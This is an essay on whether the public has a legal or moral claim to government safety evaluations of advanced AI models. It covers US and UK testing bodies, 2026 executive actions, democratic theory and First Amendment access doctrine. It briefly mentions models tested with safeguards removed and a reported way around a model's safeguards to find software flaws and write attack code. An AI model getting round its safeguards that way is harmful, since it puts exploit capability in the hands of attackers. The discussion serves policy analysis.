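# Public access to government safety evaluations of advanced AI under constitutional rights and freedom of information law

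## What governments hold on advanced AI models, and what they publish

Several governments test advanced AI models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. They check, for example, whether a model could break into a computer network or help a novice make a chemical weapon, and whether its maker's safeguards hold up against people trying to get around them. Public bodies run these tests with public money, sometimes before a model goes on sale, and do not publish most of the results. Whether anyone outside government has a legal or moral claim to those results depends first on what the records are, who holds them and what the holders already publish.

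A government evaluation is a test of a model's capabilities or safeguards that a public body runs, commissions or takes part in. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a model built by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which they told the model to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. They gave the model ten attempts and recorded how far it got each time. The American models used for comparison ran with their safeguards switched off, because a refusal would reveal little about whether a model could carry out the attack.

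CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement laboratory of the US Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026), from the AI-policy publication Transformer, puts the British budget at almost six times CAISI's, but includes a loan that CAISI received.

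UK AISI, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has no regulatory powers either, but it publishes more, and developers also publish some of its findings. Transformer notes that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models both list vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, gained a leading role in AI testing only in June 2026. The European Union's AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has a firmer legal basis than any of them, because Article 92 of the EU's AI Act empowers it to evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint experts to do so. The American and British institutes need a developer's consent unless the model is one that anyone can obtain.

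### The evaluation file

The documents and data that an evaluation produces make up its evaluation file. The file contains six kinds of record, and a rule that gives access to one kind may not give access to another.

1. The testing agreement, in which a developer and a public body settle the terms of access. CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as the trade site MeriTalk reported.
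2. Material the developer supplied. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's May announcement, which ExecutiveGov summarised. Access to a running model may leave no document behind, but instructions for using it would.
3. Test questions and tools. DualChem, which the company Scale AI built in partnership with the American centre and unveiled in October 2026, consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends. Scale holds the data back, its policy chief told FedScoop for *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), because models learn tests that circulate widely.
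4. Transcripts and scores. A transcript is the log of what a model wrote and did during a test. For Kimi K3's ten attacks on the simulated network, UK AISI and CAISI published the scores (one complete attack, and step 17 on average) without the logs.
5. The final report, such as the 21 pages of CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on another Chinese model.
6. Internal drafts and emails. CAISI finished the GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July 2026 and, as CAISI's web summary (2026) shows, released it on 17 July. Anything officials wrote to one another about the text in those nine days belongs here, along with earlier versions.

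The US government has never released most of its final reports on AI model tests. In early May 2026, NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. By then, NIST had published five assessments of particular models. Two were joint exercises with the British from late 2024, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which NIST still lists under the centre's old name. The other three, published under the CAISI name, were NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) and CAISI's evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026). Evaluations of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 followed in July.

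So the public had seen at most one in eight evaluations when NIST gave its total. All five reports published under the CAISI name evaluate Chinese models and use American models only for comparison, although CAISI's agreements are with American developers. The agreements help explain this, because those signed in 2024 made no provision for public transparency about testing, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

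### How publication in the United States narrowed

On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would hand over new models for testing before release. On Monday 11 May, Reuters found an error message in place of the announcement, and later a redirect to CAISI's home page (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). Neither the department nor the White House gave a reason at the time. A month later the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that White House officials had CAISI take the announcement down while they finished an executive order. The Hindustan Times carried the report as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (2026).

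President Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Its third section changed which agencies test what. Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role.

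The same agencies were to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model crosses the threshold, and give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. That access is subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and "nondisclosure requirements". Trump added that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence for new models.

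Trump's order contains little about publication. It directs agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but makes no provision for sharing them with the general public. It does not forbid publication, but it changes earlier steps that affect what can be published. If officials classify a testing method, the scores it produces are likely to be classified too, and developers who volunteer a model do so on the understanding that the government will keep the matter confidential.

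About a week after the signing, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect, according to the Journal's story as carried by the Hindustan Times. CAISI continued testing internally. The story relies on unnamed sources, and the White House spokeswoman who answered the Journal neither confirmed nor denied it. Members of both parties in Congress still took it seriously. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross on 26 June to ask that CAISI's research be published "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) argued that open findings help every other researcher in the field.

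In July, CAISI published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Both came out after the reported instruction, so either the halt had exceptions or someone relaxed it. Both models are Chinese, and their makers had released them for anyone to download or were about to. Reports on such models reveal no American developer's secrets and break no agreement. The two reports may also have covered less than earlier ones. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained to Lutnick on 13 August that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, though Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan had directed it to study both. Khanna (2026) relied on press reports. The drafts in the evaluation file would show whether CAISI ran those tests and someone cut the results, or never ran them.

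MeriTalk, citing Axios, reported that the White House met the 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework but did not disclose what the framework contains, who has seen it or when companies will start to use it. That same week, senators wrote to the administration to object to "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models and to ask for a clear public framework (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

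On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and by October CAISI had become CAISSI. A change in who supervises the centre matters more for access to its files. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, CNA, 2026). On 8 November two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers the Commerce Department but not every White House office, so records that move from the department to the White House could fall outside the Act.

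AP reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader. One director had lasted only days in April, and his successor resigned in July. AP also wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", which is too sweeping for July but fits the months after 12 August, when the centre last updated the Kimi K3 page. DualChem came out in October under Scale AI's name. AP compared the centre with the federal agency that crash-tests cars and shares the data with the public. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told AP that officials ought to explain decisions about AI models in public and were not doing so.

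### A public decision on unpublished grounds

The government had already made one such decision on 12 June 2026, ten days after the executive order, when Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people.

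The government did not publish the letter, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security observes in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) that this is normal for such notices, although Commerce had never used one so broadly. Reuters saw a copy, however, and reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that Lutnick feared military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries might use the models. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown identified the two provisions he invoked. One lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies, and the other lets it require a licence for goods that might end up with a foreign military intelligence service.

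Accounts of the technical grounds for the order conflict. According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, an American company warned senior officials of a way to bypass the safeguards on the models and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attack code. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence, that the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to play the problem down, but the government held the document that would show who was right, and outsiders could not read it. On 18 June, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department for the factual basis of the order and the technical evaluation behind it, in a letter released by the Office of Representative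 Liccardo (2026).

Lutnick exempted some trusted users of Mythos 5 on 26 June and withdrew all the controls four days later. He cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks" by Commerce's export-control bureau, according to Fox Business in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). That evaluation concerned who might obtain the models, and it counts as a government evaluation only so far as it rested on tests of what they can do. Anthropic had restored Fable worldwide by 1 July, Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Fable days before it went offline, with little influence on the outcome. A government file on Fable therefore very probably exists, but anyone who wanted it would need a legal rule that obliges the state to release it.

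### The legal terms

A constitutional right is the most powerful kind of claim because it binds the legislature as well as officials. If the US Constitution gave people a right to see evaluation results, a court could order their release even where Congress had passed a law to keep them secret. Such a right is hard to establish in the United States because the Constitution does not mention a general right to government information, though some other constitutions grant one explicitly.

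A statutory right comes from an ordinary law, which the legislature can narrow or repeal. The main American example is FOIA, 5 U.S.C. § 552, which lets any person request a federal agency's records and sue if the agency refuses. The UK has its own Freedom of Information Act. An executive order is neither a constitution nor a statute, and Trump's Executive Order 14409 ends with the usual clause that it creates no right enforceable in court. A person who thinks the NSA should share more of its assessments under the order therefore cannot sue on the order itself.

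A right of access is a right to obtain information from the state. Freedom of speech, which is often confused with it, protects people who share information they already have. In June 2026 Anthropic was free to publish its side of the dispute, and Reuters was free to report on a leaked letter, but neither freedom required Commerce to give the letter to anyone else who asked for it.

An exemption is a provision in a statute that allows a public body to withhold a record it would otherwise have to release. FOIA has nine, including exemptions for properly classified information, confidential business information and internal deliberation, and each of these three might apply to a different part of an evaluation file. If an agency can reasonably separate the exempt passages of a document from the rest, it must release the rest.

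The UK Freedom of Information Act applies a public interest test to many of its exemptions. Officials must weigh the case for secrecy against the case for disclosure, and release even exempt information when the public interest in release is strong enough. The US FOIA has no general test of this kind. Its nearest equivalent is the foreseeable harm rule, which lets an agency withhold exempt material only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm the interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. A public interest test would count the fact that Lutnick's letter cut off hundreds of millions of people in favour of releasing the report behind it, but the foreseeable harm rule would not, because it covers only the harm from release.

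## Does taking part in politics require access to the results?

The moral case for releasing government evaluations starts from the claim that people in a democracy, who share in governing themselves, need to know what their government knows about the things it decides.

1. People have a right to take part meaningfully in the collective decisions that govern them.
2. Taking part meaningfully requires information about the decision at hand.
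3. Governments now help to decide whether and how companies release advanced AI models.
4. Nobody can judge those decisions without the results of government evaluations. The results are necessary, and not merely useful.
5. No substitute is adequate, whether it comes from legislators, developers or independent researchers.

If all five hold, the state owes the public the results unless it has a stronger reason to withhold them. This duty is like the duty to keep a promise, which an emergency can override.

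Few people dispute the right to take part in politics, which Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights recognises. Some courts have also tied access to information to the right to vote. People disagree more about whether the right to take part entitles someone to a particular government file.

### From self-government to information

James Madison wrote in 1822 that a popular government without popular information is "but a prologue to a farce or a tragedy". The American philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn later based a theory of free speech on that idea. He modeled it on the town meeting, where citizens are sovereign and officials serve them. He held that it matters less that everyone gets to speak than that the voters hear everything worth saying.

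In *Legal Foundations of the Right to Know* (1976), the Yale law professor Thomas Emerson rejected Meiklejohn's theory as a general account of free speech. He thought it neglected the speaker's own interest in speaking and let the government, as moderator, decide what counts as relevant. But he found Meiklejohn "clear and convincing" on government information. He argued that the public, as sovereign, cannot instruct the government without information, so its right to know should extend, as a starting point, to everything the government holds.

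Emerson then made exceptions for weapon designs, espionage operations, the frank advice that officials get from subordinates, and possibly trade secrets. In AI testing, these exceptions probably cover test questions about chemical weapons, transcripts containing working attack code, much of what developers supply, and internal drafts and emails. They do not obviously cover the testing agreement or the main findings of the final report. Even one of the most generous theories of the right to know would therefore open perhaps a third of an evaluation file.

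The legal scholar Lillian BeVier took the opposite side in *An Informed Public, an Informing Press* (1980). She argued that an informed public is an ideal of democratic government, but that this does not give any citizen an enforceable right to particular information. She was objecting to a constitutional right, so a moral claim addressed to ministers and legislators can survive her objection. But anyone who bases such a claim on political participation still has to explain why evaluation results differ from schooling, free time and good newspapers, which also help people take part in politics but which nobody can demand in a fixed amount. The best explanation, I think most defenders would agree, is that the government alone holds the results and may act on them, or cite them as evidence, while refusing to show them to voters.

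### Whose decision is a release?

Lutnick's letter of June 2026, which took two of Anthropic's models offline, was plainly a public decision. The scheme in Executive Order 14409 is less clear-cut. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that the scheme lets an intelligence agency help choose which outside organisations get early access to the most capable systems. But the framework is voluntary, and if officials test a model that the company then releases on its own schedule, they have done little more than give advice.

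The strength of voters' claim to the results should probably depend on what the government does. The claim is strong where officials block a model, weaker where they only designate one, and weakest where a test has no consequence. A defender of the argument could reply that declining to step in is also a decision. That is true, but by that reasoning every unregulated product would be a public decision, and voters would have a claim to every official file on it.

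The argument that taking part in politics requires access to the results is weaker for the evaluations the United States has published, because CAISI's reports are on Chinese models. No American official controls the release of these models, and outside researchers can often download and test them.

### What a citizen needs in order to judge

A critic can deny that citizens need the results to judge a decision the government has already made. The most developed version of this argument is in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), by the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska. She begins with a common view of political authority, that a law binds people because of who made it and how, even when they think it mistaken. If citizens can authorise a policy without assessing its content, she reasons, they can also authorise one whose content they do not know, including one that the state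 hides. They need to know and approve the rules under which officials act, but not the details. She adds that officials must stay within limits citizens have set, and that there must be some way to check on them.

This argument works well for the question of obedience. Anthropic had to comply with Lutnick's letter whether or not it had seen his evidence. But taking part in politics includes voting officials out and arguing that they decided badly, and the content of the evidence matters for both. Mokrosinska addresses this with her condition about checking, which she thinks governments can meet without general disclosure, for instance by publishing later. Her argument therefore depends heavily on how good the alternatives to disclosure are.

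Withholding information does the most damage when officials rely on it to defend a policy, as the political theorist Rahul Sagar shows in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007). He cites Attorney General Alberto Gonzales, who defended the George W. Bush administration's warrantless surveillance programme by saying that it had helped greatly against terrorist attacks, but that he could give no examples because it was classified. Citizens can either trust him or make a habit of disbelieving secret evidence, and the second option makes little sense if they have agreed that the state should have some secrets.

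If the June controls were based on the reported way around Anthropic's safeguards, the company's customers were in that position. The results are necessary when officials rely on a test, because nobody can assess the decision without learning at least what the test found. The argument for a right to the results is much weaker when officials did not rely on them, though they may still be useful background.

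Few voters would read the results themselves, and few could tell whether reaching step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack is alarming. Nguyen observes in *Transparency is Surveillance* that openness often means asking experts to explain themselves to non-experts, who may judge them badly. But journalists, academics and rival engineers would read the results and argue about them in public. When the White House kept its testing framework to itself in August 2026, Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, complained that outsiders could not examine whether the benchmarks were good or even relevant, because neither the framework nor the evaluations were public.

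### Secrets kept under public rules

Kant proposed an early test for political secrecy in 1795. He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if making its maxim (the principle behind it) public would defeat the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that the test applies to the principle, so the action itself can stay secret. Police can keep the date of a raid on the mafia secret, for example, because they can announce that they carry out surprise raids. The test's weakness is that almost any principle passes if it is worded generally enough. A government could announce "we withhold working attack code", but it could just as easily announce "we withhold whatever security requires".

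The political theorist Dennis Thompson turned this into a demand for actual publicity at two levels. A government may keep a secret if it makes public both the decision to keep it and the rules for keeping it. In the version he wrote with Amy Gutmann, officials may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that they are hiding something. Citizens should be able to approve the policy beforehand and review the details afterwards. In Sagar's example, a government that wanted secret prisons would need public approval for having them, though it could stay silent about any one prison. Gutmann and Thompson call a secret "shallow" when people know it exists and "deep" when they do not.

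Applied to AI testing, this separates three things that people tend to request together.

The case for publication is strongest for the rules of testing, which include the threshold, the criteria, the list of participants and the consequences for a model that crosses the threshold. The White House fell short of this standard in 2026. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, citing an Axios report of 4 August, writes that officials planned to withhold the names of the companies covered, the criteria evaluators use and the identities of the "trusted partners" with early access. The public knew that a framework existed, so the secret was shallow, but Gutmann and Thompson would require the policy itself to be public.

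Juan Londoño writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually favors less regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for more regulation of AI, reached the same view. Its president, Brad Carson, compared AI companies with banks in a statement from the group (Rocco, *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*). He argued that auditors and savers need to know what standards a bank must meet. His comparison supports public access to the rules better than it supports access to full evaluation files. American regulators publish their capital rules, and the Federal Reserve publishes the results of its annual stress tests of the largest banks, but examiners' reports on individual banks stay confidential.

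The main argument for secrecy is that publication would help an enemy. Hickok, a critic of the order, explains that the benchmark is classified because adversaries could otherwise work out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. That is a good reason to hide test items, but it does not seem to justify hiding a list of companies or the definition of a "covered model". Londoño, who accepts that officials should withhold anything useful to an attacker, makes the same distinction. The exact threshold is a harder case, because a foreign intelligence service could learn from it what Americans consider dangerous. Even so, Woods (2018) concludes in *The Transparency Tax*, a study of the burdens openness places on lawmakers, that a state can be fully open about legal obligations with little disadvantage. The reported reason for the June halt to CAISI's publications, that officials were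 still implementing the order, weakens with each month.

A test's conclusions include whether a model crossed the threshold, how far, and what officials did about it. The public has a strong claim to these when the government acts on them. Releasing them is risky because news of a hole in a safeguard sends people looking for it, but the risk usually fades once the developer closes the hole. Jeremy Bentham argued two centuries ago that the harm from publicity is always temporary and the good it does is permanent. He admitted that he could hardly set a limit in defence and foreign relations, and an official could file cyberattack scores under defence. But the Kimi K3 report gave scores without logs, so officials can separate the two in practice.

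The case for public access is weakest for raw data. Transcripts may contain working attacks, and test questions lose their value once models have trained on them. A citizen can judge a ban from the finding and a fair description of the method, but experts who want to check the finding may need more. In his 2010 lecture *Transparency in Three Dimensions*, the law professor Frederick Schauer pointed out that openness varies with who holds the information, what it is and who gets to see it. A government could therefore publish its findings and share transcripts only with vetted researchers.

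Sagar doubts that Thompson's scheme can work, because explaining why something is secret can give the secret away. The executive judges how much harm an explanation would do, so officials can give vague reasons or none. His example is the budget of the American intelligence agencies, which officials refused for decades to disclose even as a total. William Colby, a former director of central intelligence, had predicted that publishing one figure would start a debate that quickly led to operational detail. Congress ordered publication of the total in a 2007 law, and the agencies have gone on operating. The episode supports Sagar on how long the executive can resist disclosure, but it also suggests some scepticism about the executive's forecasts of harm. His objection is weaker for AI testing so far, because governments openly say that they test models and sometimes name the models. It would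 be stronger if the NSA ran most of the tests.

### Who could stand in for the public

The public may not need to see the file if someone trustworthy reads it on their behalf, but Sagar explains why the obvious candidates, legislators with security clearances, fall short. The executive controls what reaches them. Most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee learned about Bush's warrantless wiretapping from the news, which prompted Senator Ron Wyden to say, "What do I know? I'm only on the Intelligence Committee." A member who learns something alarming cannot go public alone. A committee majority may protect a president of its own party or leak for advantage against one it opposes. Citizens also have no way to tell whether oversight is working.

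Legislative oversight has these difficulties even at its best. Hickok notes that Trump's order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Committees with a legal right to the files and a duty to publish a summary would be a much better substitute for public access than what Americans have now.

Developers' reports are valuable and already include some of UK AISI's findings, but each company chooses what goes into its report. Londoño says the purpose of government evaluation is to give a second opinion on the developer's claims, which the developer's own report cannot do.

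Independent evaluators come closest to replacing the government's results. They can test any model on sale and publish what they like. They usually lack the early access that CAISI gets and the versions with safeguards removed, and this gap matters most before release. More access would narrow it. But even a perfect independent test would show only what a model can do, not what officials knew when they acted. It could be enough for someone deciding whether to buy the model, but not for someone deciding whether the Commerce Secretary abused his power.

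Sagar concludes that democracies rely on leaks to catch abuses of secrecy, which makes him uneasy because leaks depend on the character of leakers and on the press. The June controls support his conclusion, since the public learned Lutnick's reasons because Reuters saw a copy of his letter.

### What a right of access would cost

Even a sound claim to access has to be weighed against the harm that release would cause. On the American Philosophical Association's blog (2026), a contributor describes one way to do this, called threshold deontology, in which accountability binds the state until the threat to security is severe enough for consequences to take priority. The contributor then questions whether this really makes secrecy legitimate. Applying the approach to AI testing is also difficult in practice, because the officials who measure the threat are the ones the public wants to check.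 Sagar compares this to asking a suspect to provide the evidence.

Openness also changes how people behave. Schauer calls transparency conservative because it guards against the worst outcomes and sometimes rules out the best. Publication might stop officials from approving a favoured company's model without proper scrutiny. Londoño fears that secrecy will let people suspect such favouritism whether or not it happens. But publication might also discourage developers from lending CAISI their unprotected models, which they do voluntarily. Without those tests, the public would know less than before. This seems to me the most serious drawback, and it applies far more to publishing the raw data and the developer's material than to publishing the rules.

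Who would use a right of access also matters. In *Transparency's Ideological Drift* (2018), David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, shows that reformers designed FOIA with journalists and public interest groups in mind, but commercial requesters now send more than two-thirds of the requests at agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Securities and Exchange Commission. He adds that judges have mostly deferred to the security agencies, so the Act burdens ordinary regulators and leaves the most secretive parts of government alone. Margaret Kwoka, another scholar of the Act, was troubled enough by his case to write in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, that she would have to rethink her defence of FOIA. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Returning FOIA to the Press*, she blames much of the delay that journalists face on the volume of requests unrelated to oversight.

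The same thing could happen with AI evaluations. CAISI is small and civilian, and a rival developer would have good reason to request its files, while the NSA's would stay secret. But Pozen's evidence counts more against access by request than against publication. Kwoka's review describes laws that instead tell agencies in advance which records to publish. The participation argument fits these laws better, because it concerns what voters in general need to know, and a document that one requester obtains may never reach them.

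## What the United States Constitution and state constitutions give

Anyone seeking a federal evaluation file on constitutional grounds has to persuade a court that the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press also implies a right of access. The Supreme Court has found such a right only in criminal cases, and the lower courts disagree about how much further it reaches.

### Why there is no general right

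The leading decision concerns a county jail. In March 1975 the television station KQED reported that a prisoner had killed himself in the Greystone section of the Santa Rita jail, near San Francisco, and quoted a psychiatrist who blamed conditions there for his patients' illnesses. KQED asked to inspect and film Greystone, and Sheriff Houchins refused. After KQED sued, he started monthly public tours, but these banned cameras and skipped the cells where beatings and rapes had allegedly happened. Two local branches of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, sued alongside the station. They made the argument from participation, saying that their members could not join the debate about the jail without knowing what went on inside.

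KQED lost its bid for access to a jail in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Houchins v. KQED, Inc.* (1978). Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for three justices, agreed that jails matter to the public and that better-informed people form better opinions about them. But he wrote that the precedents KQED relied on protected newspapers that wanted to publish information they already had. Borrowing an example from a 1965 case about travel to Cuba, he noted that keeping citizens out of the White House deprives them of information about how the country is run, yet they have no First Amendment right to walk in.

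Burger also worried that, because the Constitution has no standards for deciding what officials must disclose, hundreds of trial judges would each make up their own. A legislature can write such standards, and he gave FOIA as an example. Nothing in the First Amendment would help a judge decide whether to release the scores from an AI test but not the transcripts, or how long a developer should have to fix a weakness before the results are released.

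Burger's third point applies less well to AI evaluations. He thought the public had other ways to learn about the jail, because California law required health and fire officials to inspect it and a state board to publish regular reports. Trump's executive order on AI testing, as critics have pointed out, does not even require an unclassified summary for Congress.

Only seven justices took part, and Potter Stewart cast the fourth vote against KQED's broad claim. He agreed that the Constitution guarantees no access to information the government generates or controls, only equal access to what the government has opened to the public. But he would have let the station bring cameras wherever the tours went. The three dissenters, led by John Paul Stevens, thought the sheriff's secrecy was unconstitutional.

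That left some doubt about whether *Houchins* had settled the matter, and the U.S. Supreme Court removed most of it in *McBurney v. Young* (2013). Mark McBurney, a Rhode Islander, wanted records from Virginia's child support agency, whose nine-month delay he blamed for lost payments. A Virginia statute opens the state's public records only to its own citizens. McBurney and a Californian who collected property records for a living argued that this violated the Privileges and Immunities Clause, which stops a state from denying citizens of other states the "fundamental" rights it gives its own.

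Writing for a unanimous Court, Justice Samuel Alito replied that access to public information is not fundamental. He noted that English and early American courts generally let people see government records only if they had a personal stake in them. Freedom of information laws date from the 1960s, and nobody claimed that the country had been less united without them. He added that the Court had "repeatedly made clear" that the Constitution gives no right to all the information such laws provide.

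*McBurney* was not a First Amendment case, and it is compatible with a right to *some* government information. But it means that anyone seeking AI records from a state may need a local partner. Alito listed seven other states with citizens-only laws, including New Jersey and Tennessee.

### The exception for criminal proceedings

Two years after *Houchins*, in *Richmond Newspapers v. Virginia* (1980), the Court held that the public has a First Amendment right to attend criminal trials. A Virginia judge had cleared the courtroom for a murder defendant's fourth trial at the request of his lawyer, and the prosecutor did not object. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Richmond Newspapers, Inc. v. Virginia* describes the case as the first in which the justices recognised any such right to government information. Burger, who wrote the main opinion in both cases, relied on history in this one. English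 trials had been open since before the Norman Conquest, and he could not find one secret criminal trial in any American court. William Rehnquist, the only dissenter, could find no ban on closing a trial in the Constitution, according to Princeton University's *Richmond Newspapers, Inc. v. Virginia*.

Later courts adopted the method in Justice William Brennan's separate opinion. He thought the case for access was strongest where a long tradition supported it, and that judges should measure the value of access "in specifics". In his view, observing that all information bears on public issues was not enough, since that reasoning would justify access to everything.

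The U.S. Supreme Court turned this into a test for when the public has a right of access in *Press-Enterprise Co. v. Superior Court of California for the County of Riverside* (1986), known as *Press-Enterprise II*. California had charged a nurse, Robert Diaz, with murdering 12 patients with overdoses of a heart drug. A magistrate closed the 41-day preliminary hearing and then sealed the transcript. Chief Justice Burger asked whether the place and process had historically been open to the press and public ("experience"), and whether public access plays a significant positive role in the functioning of that process ("logic"). Preliminary hearings passed both parts. He gave grand juries, which meet in secret to decide whether to charge someone, as an example of a process that openness would ruin.

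Passing the test creates a presumption of public access. To overcome it, the government must show that closure is essential to protect a higher value and goes no further than necessary, and the judge must make findings specific enough for a higher court to review. The California courts had asked only whether publicity was reasonably likely to harm Diaz's trial. Burger required a substantial probability of harm and a check on whether something short of closure would be enough.

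### How far the exception reaches

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the chief immigration judge, Michael Creppy, ordered immigration judges to close every deportation hearing that the government designated "special interest". Newspapers sued in Michigan and New Jersey, and two federal appeals courts reached opposite conclusions about six weeks apart.

The newspapers won in the Sixth Circuit. In *Detroit Free Press, et al. v. Ashcroft, et al* (Keith, 2002), Judge Damon Keith reasoned that a deportation hearing works much like a trial. The government serves notice of the charges and has to prove them, the person facing deportation can bring a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses, and a judge who took no part in the investigation decides. Keith distinguished *Houchins* as a case about a special privilege for the press to enter a normally closed building. He also questioned its authority,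 because four votes are not a majority of the nine-member Court. The order failed the last part of the test because it closed a whole class of hearings with no finding about any one of them.

The Third Circuit agreed that the test applied to agency hearings but reached the opposite result. In *North Jersey Media Group, Inc. v. Ashcroft* (Becker, 2002), Chief Judge Edward Becker wrote that a presumption of openness dating from a 1964 regulation, and subject to exceptions, fell well short of the history of open criminal trials. He observed that the Constitution was drafted in closed meetings, that congressional committees did not routinely open their sessions until the mid-1970s, and that Social Security hearings remain closed.

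Becker also changed the second part of the test, reasoning that judges who ask whether openness helps must also consider how it can hurt. He accepted a statement by an FBI counterterrorism chief that terrorists could piece together harmless-looking details, such as the names of detainees, to work out what investigators knew. The Supreme Court never resolved the conflict.

*Capital Cities Media v. Chester* (1986), an earlier case cited in Becker, is closer to a request for AI safety evaluations because it concerned records rather than a hearing. A newspaper publisher wanted the files of Pennsylvania's environmental agency on an outbreak of waterborne disease, and the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment gave no right to them. Since that court found no right to records of a public health investigation into drinking water, a First Amendment claim to AI safety evaluations would have little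 chance there.

The District of Columbia Circuit, which hears many disputes over federal records, took a narrower view in *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003). Advocacy groups had asked for the names of people detained after September 11 and of their lawyers. The court upheld the government's refusal by two votes to one. It declined to extend the constitutional right to attend criminal proceedings to information the executive gathers while investigating terrorism.

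In the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and the rest of the West Coast, the right may go further. Laura Leigh, a photographer, complained that federal officials kept her too far away to document a roundup of wild horses in Nevada. Although a roundup is nothing like a trial, the appeals court held in *Leigh v. Salazar* (2012) that the trial judge had to apply the *Press-Enterprise II* test and could not simply defer to the officials' reasons for the restrictions. On reconsideration, the trial judge ruled for the government again.

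The Sixth Circuit has since narrowed *Detroit Free Press*. Dan McCaleb, a journalist, sued to attend meetings of a Tennessee commission that recommends changes to court rules and has met in private since 2018. In *McCaleb v. Long*, decided in September 2025, the judges ruled against him because the commission gives advice and does not decide cases. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2025), they read *Detroit Free Press* as extending the test only to agency proceedings that decide cases. The meetings had once been open, but this did not help McCaleb. His lawyers at the Liberty Justice Center objected that governments could now shut out the public by labelling a process "advisory", and in February 2026 McCaleb asked the Supreme Court to review the decision.

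### The test applied to an AI evaluation

Suppose a journalist in San Francisco sues for the final report of a federal test on an unreleased American model. San Francisco is a sensible place to sue because federal law lets people sue a federal agency where they live, and the Ninth Circuit has the most favorable precedent.

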